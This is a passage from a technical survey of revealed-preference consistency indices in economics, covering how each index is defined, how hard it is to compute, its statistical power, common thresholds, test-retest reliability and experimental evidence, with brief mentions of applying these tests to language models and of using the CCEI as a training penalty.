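The CCEI shrinks all three budgets in example A, although changing one would be enough. In 1990 Varian proposed giving each purchase its own fraction eₜ and keeping these fractions as close to 1 as possible. Cutting the first budget to just under $8 removes the preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), so the opposite preference can stay. The adjustments are therefore (0.8, 1, 1), though (1, 0.8, 1) would do equally well. The first fraction can approach 0.8 but not reach it, because at exactly 0.8 the first comparison would be a tie and the second would still be strict, which GARP forbids.

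Combining the adjustments into one number requires a rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines a version that takes their average, which is 2.8/3, or about 0.93, for example A. Another version minimizes the sum of the squared cuts. The two versions can lead to different budgets being adjusted. Suppose a researcher could repair a record by cutting either one budget by 30 percent or two budgets by 20 percent each. The single cut would give the higher average, while the two smaller cuts would give the lower sum of squares.

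Other rules lead to other indices, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues point out in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. If only the largest cut counts, the result is the CCEI. If every fraction must be 1 or 0, each purchase counts fully or not at all, and the result is the Houtman–Maks index, proposed in 1985. This index is the largest share of the observations that is consistent when the rest are dropped. Dropping either one of the first two purchases makes Example A consistent, so its index is 2/3.

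The Houtman–Maks index does not measure the size of a contradiction. It would still be 2/3 if the shopper had passed over baskets that were only a cent cheaper. But it can be computed without prices, so it works for menus and paired comparisons. It also suits the priced surveys that Seror studies, because their budgets start from different corners of the answer scale and so have no common point to shrink toward.

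### The money pump and minimum cost indices

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. Suppose a trader knows the shopper's choices in example A. He buys (4, 2) for $8 at the second prices and (2, 4) for $8 at the first prices. He then sells her each basket for the $10 she was willing to pay when she chose it. He makes $4 from the $20 she spends, so the index for this cycle is 4/20, or 0.2.

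For a cycle of m purchases, numbered so that each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, the formula is

[p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ · (xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁ · x₁ + p₂ · x₂ + … + pₘ · xₘ]

The formula applies only if the shopper could afford every step. Polisson and Quah describe a shopper who buys (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2. She spends 10 in all, but would have spent 8 if she had bought the large basket at the low prices and the small one at the high prices. Her choices are still consistent, because what she spent the first time would not have bought the large basket. She may want more food during a festival, when food is expensive.

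A record with several cycles has several money pumps, and researchers usually report their mean or median. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a record of three purchases that contains three cycles, with values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and a mean of about 0.19. With averaging, someone who adds a small contradiction to a large one can get a better score. Some researchers also leave out longer cycles. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, for example, average only over cycles of two purchases.

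Dean and Martin's minimum cost index (2016) reflects both the number and size of the contradictions. Each comparison has a cost, pₜ · (xₜ − xₛ), which is how much cheaper the rejected basket would have been. The researcher finds the cheapest set of comparisons that must be ignored to remove every contradiction, then divides its total cost by the shopper's total spending. In example A, ignoring either of the two conflicting comparisons costs $2, and she spent $30 in total, so the index is 2/30.

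The table below gives the index values for example A, for the same record without its harmless third purchase, and for example B, the cycle of three purchases in which no two contradict each other. Higher scores mean more consistent choices for the CCEI, the Varian average and Houtman–Maks, and less consistent choices for the other two.

| Index | Example A | A without the third purchase | Example B |
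|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Varian adjustments | (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1) | (0.6, 1, 1) |
| Varian average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Money pump | 4/20 = 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Minimum cost | 2/30 = 0.07 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| Houtman–Maks | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Removing the third purchase leaves the CCEI and the money pump unchanged but worsens the other three scores. A shopper who contradicts herself once and then makes a hundred purchases that add no violations will have a Houtman–Maks index close to 1 and a minimum cost index close to 0. Her CCEI will still be 0.8, since new purchases can lower a CCEI but never raise it. Comparing people with records of different lengths is therefore risky with any of these indices. The choice of index also matters, since Houtman–Maks scores examples A and B the same and all the others rate B as worse.

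### The swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index (2015) starts from the possible rankings of the options instead of the contradictions in a person's choices. For each ranking, the researcher counts the options on each menu that rank above the one the person chose, because these would have to swap places with the chosen option for the ranking to explain the choice. The index is the lowest average count that any ranking produces.

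Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, and then picks tea from a menu of all three. The ranking tea, coffee, juice explains every choice except juice over tea, which needs one swap. The other five rankings need two, two, three, three and four swaps. The lowest total is one swap over four choices, so the index is 0.25. The ranking with the fewest swaps is called the swaps preference, and *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes it as the welfare ranking closest to the data.

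The number of swaps also reflects how bad a choice was. Suppose someone's other choices firmly establish her ranking of ten dishes, but she once picks the wrong dish from the full list. Picking her second favorite counts as one swap, and picking her least favorite counts as nine. The Houtman–Maks index drops one choice in either case.

The swaps index is less useful for judging whether someone's preferences are cyclic. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) criticizes it for largely ignoring violations of stochastic transitivity. Suppose one person always picks A over B and B over C, but picks C over A 60 percent of the time. Another follows the ranking A, B, C in 75 percent of her choices from every pair. If each pair comes up equally often, the first person's index is 0.2 and the second's is 0.25. The first person gets the better score, even though only her majority choices form a cycle.

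*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) notes that the method does not apply directly to budgets, which contain infinitely many baskets. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) replaces the count with the area of the part of each budget that the shopper would have liked better than what she bought. In example A, any utility function must rank one of the first two baskets at least as high as the other. If it favors (4, 2), then on the second occasion she could have done better with any affordable basket that contained more than (4, 2). These baskets fill a triangle with corners at (4, 2), (6, 2) and (4, 3), and its area is 1 out of the budget's 25. The area is the same if the function favors (2, 4). Some utility functions make the total area of any other affordable improvements arbitrarily small, so the index is 1.

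### Which indices are hard to compute

Cherchye and colleagues give an exact method for computing the CCEI whose running time grows only a little faster than the square of the number of purchases. They also prove that computing Varian's index is NP-hard. If a method could always compute it in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of purchases, similarly fast methods would exist for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

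The Houtman–Maks index is also NP-hard to compute, and no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation of either index unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. For Houtman–Maks, this rules out a guarantee of finding a consistent set of purchases at least half as large as the largest one, or even a hundredth as large. The proof converts another hard problem into shopping data. Suppose a host wants to invite as many people as possible without inviting two who have quarreled. For each person, the researcher invents a purchase of one unit of that person's own good at a price of 1. On that occasion, the goods of people they have quarreled with are almost free, and all other goods cost 2. Two purchases contradict each other exactly when the two people have quarreled, so the largest consistent set of purchases gives the largest possible guest list.

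*A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) presents a fast pass-or-fail test for surveys of the kind Seror studies, but proves that the Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard for these surveys, as it is for shopping data. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves that the minimum cost index is also NP-hard. If we draw each comparison as an arrow, computing this index means finding the cheapest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. Computer scientists have studied that problem for decades and have developed several approximation methods.

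NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real records are often manageable. Kader reports that Demuynck and Rehbeck (2023) expressed the average Varian, Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices as mixed-integer linear programs, which standard software usually solves very quickly. Some unknowns in these programs must be whole numbers, while others can take any value. For Houtman–Maks, each purchase can have a variable that is 1 if the researcher keeps it and 0 if not, and each basket can have a utility number. Each kept purchase must have at least as much utility as every basket that was affordable at the time, and more than any that was strictly cheaper. The software maximizes the number of purchases kept. In example A, the first two purchases would each need more utility than the other, so the software drops one of them.

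A different problem with the mean money pump is the number of cycles. With 25 purchases there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of exactly ten purchases, and Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the mean is NP-hard. They showed that the largest and smallest values are easy to find, but these only bound the mean. Kader estimates the mean from random samples.

1. Put the purchases in a random order.
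2. Turn every run of neighboring purchases into a possible cycle by linking the last one back to the first. Also pair up every two purchases that are not neighbors. With n purchases this produces (n − 1)² possible cycles.
3. Calculate the money pump for each one that violates GARP, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with new random orders and take a weighted average.

The weights are necessary because short cycles appear more often. With three purchases there are six possible orders. Each pair appears in all six, but each cycle of three appears in only three, so the cycle needs twice the weight. The estimate approaches the true mean as the number of sampled orders grows.

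Kader applied the method to 396 households whose supermarket purchases violated GARP. The calculation took seconds, had almost no measurable bias, and gave results close to those Echenique, Lee and Shum had obtained from cycles of at most four purchases. This supports their shortcut, but the sampling gives more information about short cycles than about long ones, because a random order seldom produces a long chain in which the shopper could afford every step.

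### Accuracy and continuity

A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that a record satisfies GARP. In an example from Chen, Lanier and Quah, a shopper spends $12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and $12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). On the first occasion (2, 5) would have cost $9, so she strictly prefers (4, 4). On the second occasion (4, 4) would have cost exactly $12, so (2, 5) is revealed at least as good, which violates GARP. But if the second budget shrinks by any amount, (4, 4) is no longer affordable and the contradiction disappears. The record therefore passes at every e below 1, and its CCEI is 1.

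The minimum cost index also misses this violation, because ignoring a tie costs nothing. The money pump index is 3/24, or 0.125, and the Houtman–Maks index is 1/2, so both detect it. But both are very sensitive to small changes. If the shopper had bought (3.99, 4.02) the first time, she would still have spent $12, but the basket would have cost $12.03 at the second prices. Her choices would then satisfy GARP, the money pump index would fall from 0.125 to 0, and the Houtman–Maks index would rise from 1/2 to 1.

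Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that every index has one of these two defects, because no index can be both accurate and continuous. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score to the records that satisfy GARP and to no others, and continuous if tiny changes in prices or quantities can cause only tiny changes in the score. The result follows from the example, where the record satisfies GARP as the first basket moves along its budget line toward (4, 4) but violates it at (4, 4) itself. An accurate index gives a perfect score at every point before (4, 4). If it were also continuous, it would have to give a perfect score at (4, 4) too, which would make it inaccurate because GARP fails there.

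Houtman–Maks and the money pump are accurate but not continuous. The CCEI, Varian's index and the area version of the swaps index are continuous, but they are not accurate because they can give a perfect score to an inconsistent record. They do this only when an arbitrarily small change in the baskets would make the record consistent, a property that Chen, Lanier and Quah call essential accuracy. These indices still give the same score to someone with one such borderline contradiction and someone with twenty.

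Borderline cases also complicate the search for the utility function that fits best. In the example, every increasing and continuous utility function leaves the shopper wasting some money on at least one occasion, but some functions make the waste as small as one likes, so no function is best by the CCEI. For some narrower theories, an index can be both accurate and continuous. This is true of expected utility with risk aversion, because the limit of a sequence of consistent records is itself consistent.

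An experimenter can mostly avoid the borderline cases. Andrews, who proposes 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training AI models, proves that under certain conditions a CCEI of 1 almost surely means that GARP holds. The main conditions are that the experimenter draws each set of prices independently from a continuous range, and that the chooser spends the whole budget and responds only to current prices and income. An exact tie then has probability zero. Round prices and whole-number quantities break these conditions, and Murphy and Banerjee argued in 2015 that GARP violations with a CCEI of 1 are not as rare as one might think.

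### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI. Echenique argues that many papers are wrong to describe a person with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of her income. To waste money is to spend more than some goal requires, and he argues that the goal cannot be her utility because no utility function is compatible with her choices.

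Unlike the CCEI, the money pump index measures how much a consumer could have saved while buying the same baskets. Suppose she spends $10 on (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and $10 on (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The first basket would have cost $8 at the second prices, and the second would have cost $5 at the first prices, so her CCEI is 0.8. If she had bought each basket at the other's prices, she would have spent $13 instead of $20, so her money pump index is 35 percent.

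Polisson and Quah defend a more careful version of the claim. They take a utility function, which need not explain all the shopper's choices, and ask how little she could have spent to reach the utility of each basket she bought. In example A, any such function ranks one of the first two baskets at least as high as the other. When she bought the lower-ranked one, she could have had the other for $8, so under every utility function she could have done at least as well on some purchase for 20 percent less. Under some utility functions, she could never have saved appreciably more than 20 percent on any purchase. A CCEI of 0.8 means that both statements are true.

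They also argue that cost matters, because shopping records usually cover only some of what a household buys. If the household could have obtained equally good groceries for less, it would have had more money for everything else.

Echenique accepts this interpretation and recommends its wording, but points out that it concerns a single purchase. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) makes this explicit in a formula for 1 − CCEI. For each utility function, the formula takes the largest percentage that the shopper wasted on any occasion, and 1 − CCEI is the smallest of these values across all utility functions. 1 − CCEI can be far larger than the percentage she wasted overall. In example A, some utility functions imply that she wasted little more than $2 of the $30 she spent, or about 7 percent.

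In 2020, Dziewulski gave the CCEI a psychological interpretation, as reflecting how large the difference between two baskets must be for a person to notice it. She may be unable to tell similar baskets apart, like a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, so her choice shows a preference only if the difference is large enough for her to notice. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) describes such a person as having thick indifference curves, meaning that she treats a whole band of baskets as equally good. This interpretation makes sense of small violations but is less convincing for a CCEI of 0.5, which would require her not to notice that one basket costs twice as much as another.

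Neither interpretation justifies treating a higher CCEI as a sign of greater rationality, as many studies do. Echenique argues against this using shoppers with two selves, each of which spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The prices of four goods are (2, 3, 1, 1) when the first self shops and (1, 1, 2, 3) when the second does. One shopper's first self divides the budget equally between goods 1 and 2, and her second self divides it equally between goods 3 and 4. Her CCEI is 0.42. Another shopper's selves buy the same pairs but spend 90% of the budget on the first good in each pair and 10% on the second, and her CCEI is 0.48. Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between the two selves' budget shares, which makes the second shopper less stable (1.28, against 1 for the first) even though her CCEI is higher.

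This example depends on how distance is measured. Each shopper's two selves spend on entirely different goods, so adding up the absolute differences between their spending shares makes the two shoppers equally unstable. Echenique calls the measure used in the example arbitrary but reasonable, and gives a second example that does not need it. Alice and Bob now have the same two selves. One spends 10 percent of the budget on the first good and 90 percent on the second, and the other does the reverse. Alice's second self makes only the last of her ten purchases, while Bob's makes every other purchase. With budgets of 1 and prices that alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), both shoppers have a CCEI of 0.8. The remaining rows are calculated from the same purchases.

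| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Money pump, mean over two-purchase cycles | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Varian average | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The CCEI and this version of the money pump measure how serious a contradiction is but not how many choices it affects, so only the other three indices separate Alice from Bob. A single unusual purchase can also largely determine a CCEI. Echenique cites a 2018 study by Opatrny in which low CCEI values often came from one observation.

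The score also depends on which budgets a person faces. In another of Echenique's examples, the first self spends 98 percent of the budget on the second of three goods, and the other self spends 98 percent on the third. When the first self shops, the third good costs a tenth as much as the others. If the second good is the cheap one when the other self shops, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first good is the cheap one instead, there is no violation, even though each self has the same preferences as before.

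Regressions need a stronger assumption, because they treat a rise in the CCEI from 0.5 to 0.55 as equivalent to a rise from 0.8 to 0.85. In the example with four goods, the relation between the CCEI and instability is curved, so equal changes in the CCEI correspond to unequal changes in instability. A linear regression on the CCEI would then give biased estimates of how instability varies with income or education.

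Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and it is precise as a statement about the worst purchase. Echenique's examples count most against using it to rank people. Echenique recommends reporting several indices together and explaining the weaknesses of each. Echenique also sketches a direct measure of instability, in which the researcher fits a separate utility function to each purchase and calculates how far apart the functions must be. The measure is zero exactly when one function can explain the whole record.

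## Whether a test could have failed: power, chance and thresholds

A record of one purchase always satisfies GARP and has a CCEI of 1, and longer records can be almost as uninformative. Suppose someone with no preferences faces the first two budgets of example A, 2x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 10, where x is apples and y is loaves. She picks a basket at random from each budget line, with every point equally likely.

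The lines cross where x and y are both 10/3. She violates GARP only if she could have afforded each basket when she picked the other. On the first line, x runs from 0 to 5, and at the second prices she could afford the baskets with x of at least 10/3, which are a third of the line. By symmetry, she could afford a third of the second line at the first prices. The two picks are independent, so the probability of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. She passes eight times in nine, so we learn very little about a real shopper who passes the same test.

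Some budgets make a violation impossible. Suppose prices stay the same and income doubles, so that a consumer's budget line moves from 2x + y = 10 to 2x + y = 20. On the second occasion she can afford every basket on the lower line, but on the first she can afford no basket on the higher line. Her choices can therefore only reveal a preference for the second basket over the first. Violations are also impossible with any number of nested budgets, each lying wholly inside the next. A basket chosen from a larger budget can be revealed preferred to one chosen from a smaller budget, but a cycle would need at least one preference in the opposite direction.

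Annual spending data come close to this. Blundell, Browning and Crawford warned in 2003 that GARP tests may be weak on such data, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable (cited in Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, 2013).

### Bronars's measure of power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects inconsistency in an inconsistent chooser. To calculate it, a researcher must assume how an inconsistent person chooses. In 1987 Bronars proposed simulating many shoppers who face the same budgets as the real ones but choose at random. The power is the share of these simulated shoppers who violate GARP. For the two budgets above, it is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

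Bronars proposed three ways to generate random choices. Method 1, which most researchers use, makes every point on the budget line equally likely. Method 2 draws random spending shares that have the same average for every good, and Method 3 centers the random shares on what real people spent. For an experiment on altruism that Andreoni and colleagues examine, these methods give powers of 75, 59 and 44 percent. A reported power therefore means little unless the researcher states which kind of randomness they assumed.

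Another approach is to build artificial subjects from real choices by drawing, for each budget, one of the baskets that actual subjects chose. Suppose Ann buys (1, 8) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), while Ben buys (4, 2) and (8, 1) at the same prices. Both are consistent. But one in four artificial subjects will get Ben's first basket and Ann's second, which contradict each other, so the power is 25 percent. If Ann had bought (1, 8) and (8, 1), and Ben (2, 6) and (6, 2), no combination would produce a violation and the power would be zero. Andreoni and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that resampling can give higher or lower power than Bronars's method. The resampled power depends on whether the budgets cross near the baskets that people want.

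However, resampling can create artificial subjects who resemble no real person. If half the population strongly prefers apples and the other half strongly prefers bread, many artificial subjects will favor apples on one budget and bread on the next, which exaggerates the test's power. Andreoni and colleagues therefore propose drawing mostly from people whose other choices were similar. The researcher must decide how similar, and no answer is clearly best. If the requirement is too strict, the artificial subjects reproduce the real ones.

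All these methods assume that an inconsistent person chooses at random every time. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, instead lets the shopper allocate only a fraction of her spending at random, and calculates the test's power for every fraction. A test that nearly always detects fully random choices may still miss someone who allocates only a tenth of her spending at random.

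### Why scores from different designs are not comparable

Power rises quickly with the number of choices. Suppose the researcher offers each of the two budgets n times. A random chooser violates GARP if at least one of her picks from each line falls in the third she could afford at the other prices. This happens with probability (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)². Her expected CCEI falls as n grows.

| Times each budget is offered | Random choosers who violate GARP | Their mean CCEI |
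|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.70 |

The choosers are equally random in every row. A score of 0.90 on the 20 choices in the last row is higher than about nine in ten of them get, while a score of 0.98 on two choices is no better than the average for random choosers.

Real people's scores also fall as more of their choices are included. Dembo and colleagues recalculated scores using random sets of 25 of each subject's 50 choices. The mean score on the version of the CCEI that also requires choices to respect dominance was 0.908 with 25 choices and 0.875 with all 50.

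Smaller price differences between budgets make GARP violations more common but limit how severe they can be. If the budgets are kx + y = 10 and x + ky = 10, with k above 1, the part of each line that is affordable at the other prices is 1/(k + 1) of its length. So someone who picks one point at random from each line violates GARP 23 percent of the time with k = 1.1, about twice as often as with k = 2. But the lowest possible CCEI is 1/k, which is 0.91 with k = 1.1 and 0.5 with k = 2.

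The number of goods also affects a test's power. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects whose choices were random except that they always respected dominance, then scored how consistent those choices were with expected utility theory. When the subjects bought tokens for two possible states of the world, more than 80 percent scored above 0.9. With three states, just over 20 percent did. The experiment with two states could therefore hardly distinguish expected utility from other theories that respect dominance.

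The benchmark differs between two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues compare. Under Method 1, random choosers have a mean CCEI of 0.88 on the budgets from the altruism experiment and 0.82 on those from an experiment about gambles. The gambles experiment had more budgets, and its power was 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for the altruism experiment.

### Predictive success

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by its pass rate minus the share of possible outcomes that it allows. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this measure of predictive success to shopping data. In practice, the formula is:

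predictive success = share of real people who pass − share of random choosers who pass

The second term is 1 minus Bronars's power. With the two budgets above, random choosers pass 8/9 of the time, so even if every real shopper passes, predictive success is only 1 − 8/9 = 1/9, or about 0.11. If 90 percent pass, it is about 0.01. If 80 percent pass, it is about −0.09, which means real shoppers pass less often than random choosers. With nested budgets everyone passes, so predictive success is always zero.

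Beatty and Crawford argue that a high pass rate may be strong support for economic theory, or may only show that almost any behavior would pass. They applied a measure that accounts for how easy the test is to pass to a large panel of Spanish consumers, and concluded that it could radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

The result also depends on what counts as passing. In the altruism experiment, 91 percent of subjects satisfied GARP, compared with 25 percent of Method 1's random choosers, so predictive success was 0.66. In the gambling experiment, 56 percent of subjects and 9 percent of random choosers passed, so it was 0.47. If a CCEI of at least 0.95 is enough to pass, predictive success is 0.57 in the altruism experiment (0.98 − 0.41) and 0.66 in the gambling experiment (0.86 − 0.20), reversing their order. Many gambling subjects made only small mistakes, so requiring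 perfect consistency greatly lowers their pass rate.

Predictive success describes a group of people facing a particular set of budgets, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether any one of them was choosing at random.

### The 0.95 and 0.90 cut-offs

Many papers classify a person as approximately rational if her CCEI exceeds a fixed threshold. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, trace the most common thresholds to their origins. Varian suggested 0.95 in 1991 but admitted that this was mainly for sentimental reasons. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv used 0.90 in 2007 because most random choosers in their experiment scored below it.

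The reason for using 0.90 is better, but it applies only to the budgets in that experiment. On the budgets from the altruism experiment, 54 percent of random choosers score at least 0.90, and 41 percent at least 0.95. The choice of cut-off can also largely determine the main result. Only 16 percent of Dembo and colleagues' subjects had a CCEI of 1, but 63 percent scored above 0.95.

### Testing for measurement error

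Varian proposed a statistical test in 1985 that assumes the shopper is perfectly consistent and the researcher has recorded her purchases with error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same known standard deviation σ for every quantity. The researcher finds the changes to the recorded quantities that satisfy GARP with the smallest sum of squares, then divides that sum by σ² to get the test statistic. If the shopper is consistent, removing the actual errors would also make the data satisfy GARP, so the smallest sum can't exceed the sum of the squared errors. The sum of the squared errors, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution. If the test statistic exceeds that distribution's critical value, measurement error is unlikely to explain the violations.

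In example A, the two conflicting purchases are (4, 2) and (2, 4). Changing them to (3.6, 1.8) and (2.4, 4.2) makes the baskets cost the same at the first prices, and any further change in that direction removes the contradiction. The squared changes add up to 0.4. With four recorded quantities, the 5 percent critical value is about 9.5, so the researcher rejects consistency if 0.4/σ² is larger than 9.5, that is, if σ is below about 0.2. If the records are typically wrong by a quarter of an apple or loaf, the shopper may be consistent.

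The answer therefore depends on the size of the error, which researchers seldom know. It also depends on units, because assuming the same error for every good treats a kilogram of rice like a kilogram of saffron. Echenique, Lee and Shum developed a similar test in 2011 for errors in prices instead of quantities, but it also needs an estimate of their size. Both tests are easier to pass when the data are weak. For example, someone who chooses at random from nested budgets will always pass.

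### Making inconsistency the null hypothesis

Cherchye and colleagues reverse the burden of proof by making random choice the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data refute it. Under this hypothesis, a shopper draws the ratio between goods, such as two apples per loaf, from the same distribution on each occasion, regardless of prices or income. Each of her ratios was then equally likely to occur on any of the budgets, so the researcher can test the hypothesis by shuffling the ratios among the budgets.

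1. Calculate the CCEI of the actual record.
2. Keep the budgets fixed and reassign the observed ratios among them. Scale each basket so that it uses up its new budget.
3. Calculate the CCEI of every reshuffled record, or of a large random sample of them.
4. The p-value is the share of these records that score at least as high as the actual one. Reject random choice if it is small enough, for example at most 5 percent.

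In one example from Cherchye and colleagues, nine purchases have a CCEI of 0.984. Nine ratios can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and 2.49 percent of these arrangements have a CCEI at least that high, so random choice can be rejected at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. With 50 purchases there are more than 10⁶⁴ arrangements, so they sample up to 10,000.

Unlike Bronars's method, this test doesn't require the researcher to assume a distribution of random choices. It also bases each person's cut-off on her own budgets and the ratios she chose. *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (2025), the published version, emphasizes that the test is valid for any number of purchases. But short records rarely lead to a rejection. Three purchases have only six possible arrangements, and the actual one always counts among those that score at least as high, so the p-value can't be lower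 than 1/6.

Cherchye and colleagues simulated shoppers with a CCEI of at least 0.95 to measure how often the test can tell consistent choice from random choice. With eight purchases and a 5 percent significance level, the test rejected random choice for 8 percent of the simulated shoppers when there were two goods, 49 percent when there were four and 95 percent when there were sixteen. With 20 purchases, it rejected random choice for practically all of them, even with two goods.

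Cherchye and colleagues then applied the test to people. In an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, each subject made 50 choices about dividing money. At the 5 percent level, the test rejected random choice for 82 percent of the 76 subjects who divided money between themselves and one other person, and for 92 percent of the 65 whose choices involved three goods. In supermarket data, it rejected random choice for only 30 percent of 494 households, even though the median household had a CCEI of 0.97.

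*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports a mean CCEI of 0.87 for 154 people in another experiment, each of whom chose from 50 budgets with three goods. The supermarket households had a higher mean, 0.95, but most of them could have reached their scores by chance. This does not prove that they chose at random. The simulated shoppers faced prices that varied by up to a factor of ten, and a household that sees only small price changes has few opportunities to show that it is consistent.

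A stricter theory can make consistency easier to detect. Cherchye and colleagues also tested the households for quasilinear preferences, under which an extra dollar for other goods is always worth the same. The median CCEI fell to 0.84, but random choice fit the stricter theory even worse, so they could reject random choice for 39 percent of households, up from 30 percent.

The test's main weakness is that it counts some orderly behavior as random. A person who always eats two units of cereal with one of milk has a stable preference, but shuffling identical ratios changes nothing, so her p-value is 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that more of any good is always better. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob toss a coin each week to decide who shops, and each always buys a favorite ratio of cereal to milk. The household counts as a random consumer even though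 both members know what they want. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore doesn't show that a consumer is confused.

Researchers who test many choosers must also allow for some passing by chance. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) applied a variant of the test to 39 language models, and seven passed at the 5 percent level. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed on average.

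### Reliability of the indices

A test can distinguish people from random choosers but still be unable to distinguish one person from another. Many studies try to compare individuals this way, correlating their consistency scores with education, wealth or brain activity. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people keep the same scores when measured twice, using eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

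They use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of measurement error. By the standard they adopted, values below 0.5 are poor, those from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and those above 0.75 are good.

In a preregistered study, 148 people made hypothetical choices about sharing money with their best friend at varying exchange rates. Each person completed two rounds of 40 choices in each of three formats: a diagram, a list of bundles and a slider. More than 99.9 percent of artificial subjects, whose choices were resampled from the real ones, violated GARP, so the test had ample power. Even so, the CCEI's reliability between rounds was 0.52 for the diagram, 0.50 for the list and 0.43 for the slider. For the Houtman–Maks index, the figures were 0.51, 0.64 and 0.34, in the same order. Scores also agreed poorly across formats,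 with correlations for the CCEI of 0.41 in the first round and 0.37 in the second.

About five months later, 97 of the participants returned. The CCEI's reliability over that period was 0.51, about the same as within a single session. In five published datasets, its reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.50. No dataset reached the threshold for good reliability with either index.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the similarity between participants, most of whom were highly consistent. Suppose true scores and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 0.03. The reliability is then 0.03²/(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.5. In a more varied population, where true scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, the same instrument would have a reliability of 0.9. Two findings support their explanation. Each person's scores varied fairly little when there were at least 20 choices, and letting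 people revise some of their choices improved neither consistency nor reliability. The second finding is weaker evidence, since an earlier study by Breig and Feldman found that revisions did make choices more consistent.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If a trait has a true correlation of 0.3 with consistency and is measured perfectly, its correlation with a consistency score that has a reliability of 0.5 will be about 0.21. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found no correlation between people's scores in a supermarket and in an experiment, even after controlling for power. Adding choices should reduce measurement error, but it also tires people. In the 148-person study, 10 participants said they were very fatigued after the first round and 29 after the second.

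Aguiar and Kashaev cite these results as a reason not to follow Andrews's proposal to train AI models with a penalty based on the CCEI. That conclusion seems too strong. The results show that the CCEI is poor at ranking people who are all fairly consistent. A training penalty instead compares a model's outputs before and after an adjustment, and those outputs may differ in consistency much more than people do.

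## What budget experiments and shopping data show about people

In budget experiments, people choose far more consistently than random choosers do, but few are perfectly consistent over a long series of choices. In one of the earliest tests, held in a psychiatric hospital, Battalio and colleagues periodically made large changes to the prices in the patients' shop and recorded what women patients bought (described in *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001). Between 5 and 50 percent of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how the researchers allowed for recording errors.

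The patients' tastes could have changed between one set of prices and the next. Later experimenters avoided this by having each person make all her choices in one sitting and then carrying out one chosen at random. In 1997 Sippel did this with 42 students, who divided ten budgets among eight goods. Of these students, 24 violated GARP.

### Snacks and gifts

Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates. Each got 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of chips and boxes of juice. The combinations were all the whole-number points on a budget line, so the children didn't need to do arithmetic. Participants circled their favorite on each page, went through the pages again to make changes, and took home what they had chosen on one page.

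| Group | Choices involved in a violation, out of 11 | No violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Artificial subjects, resampled from real choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

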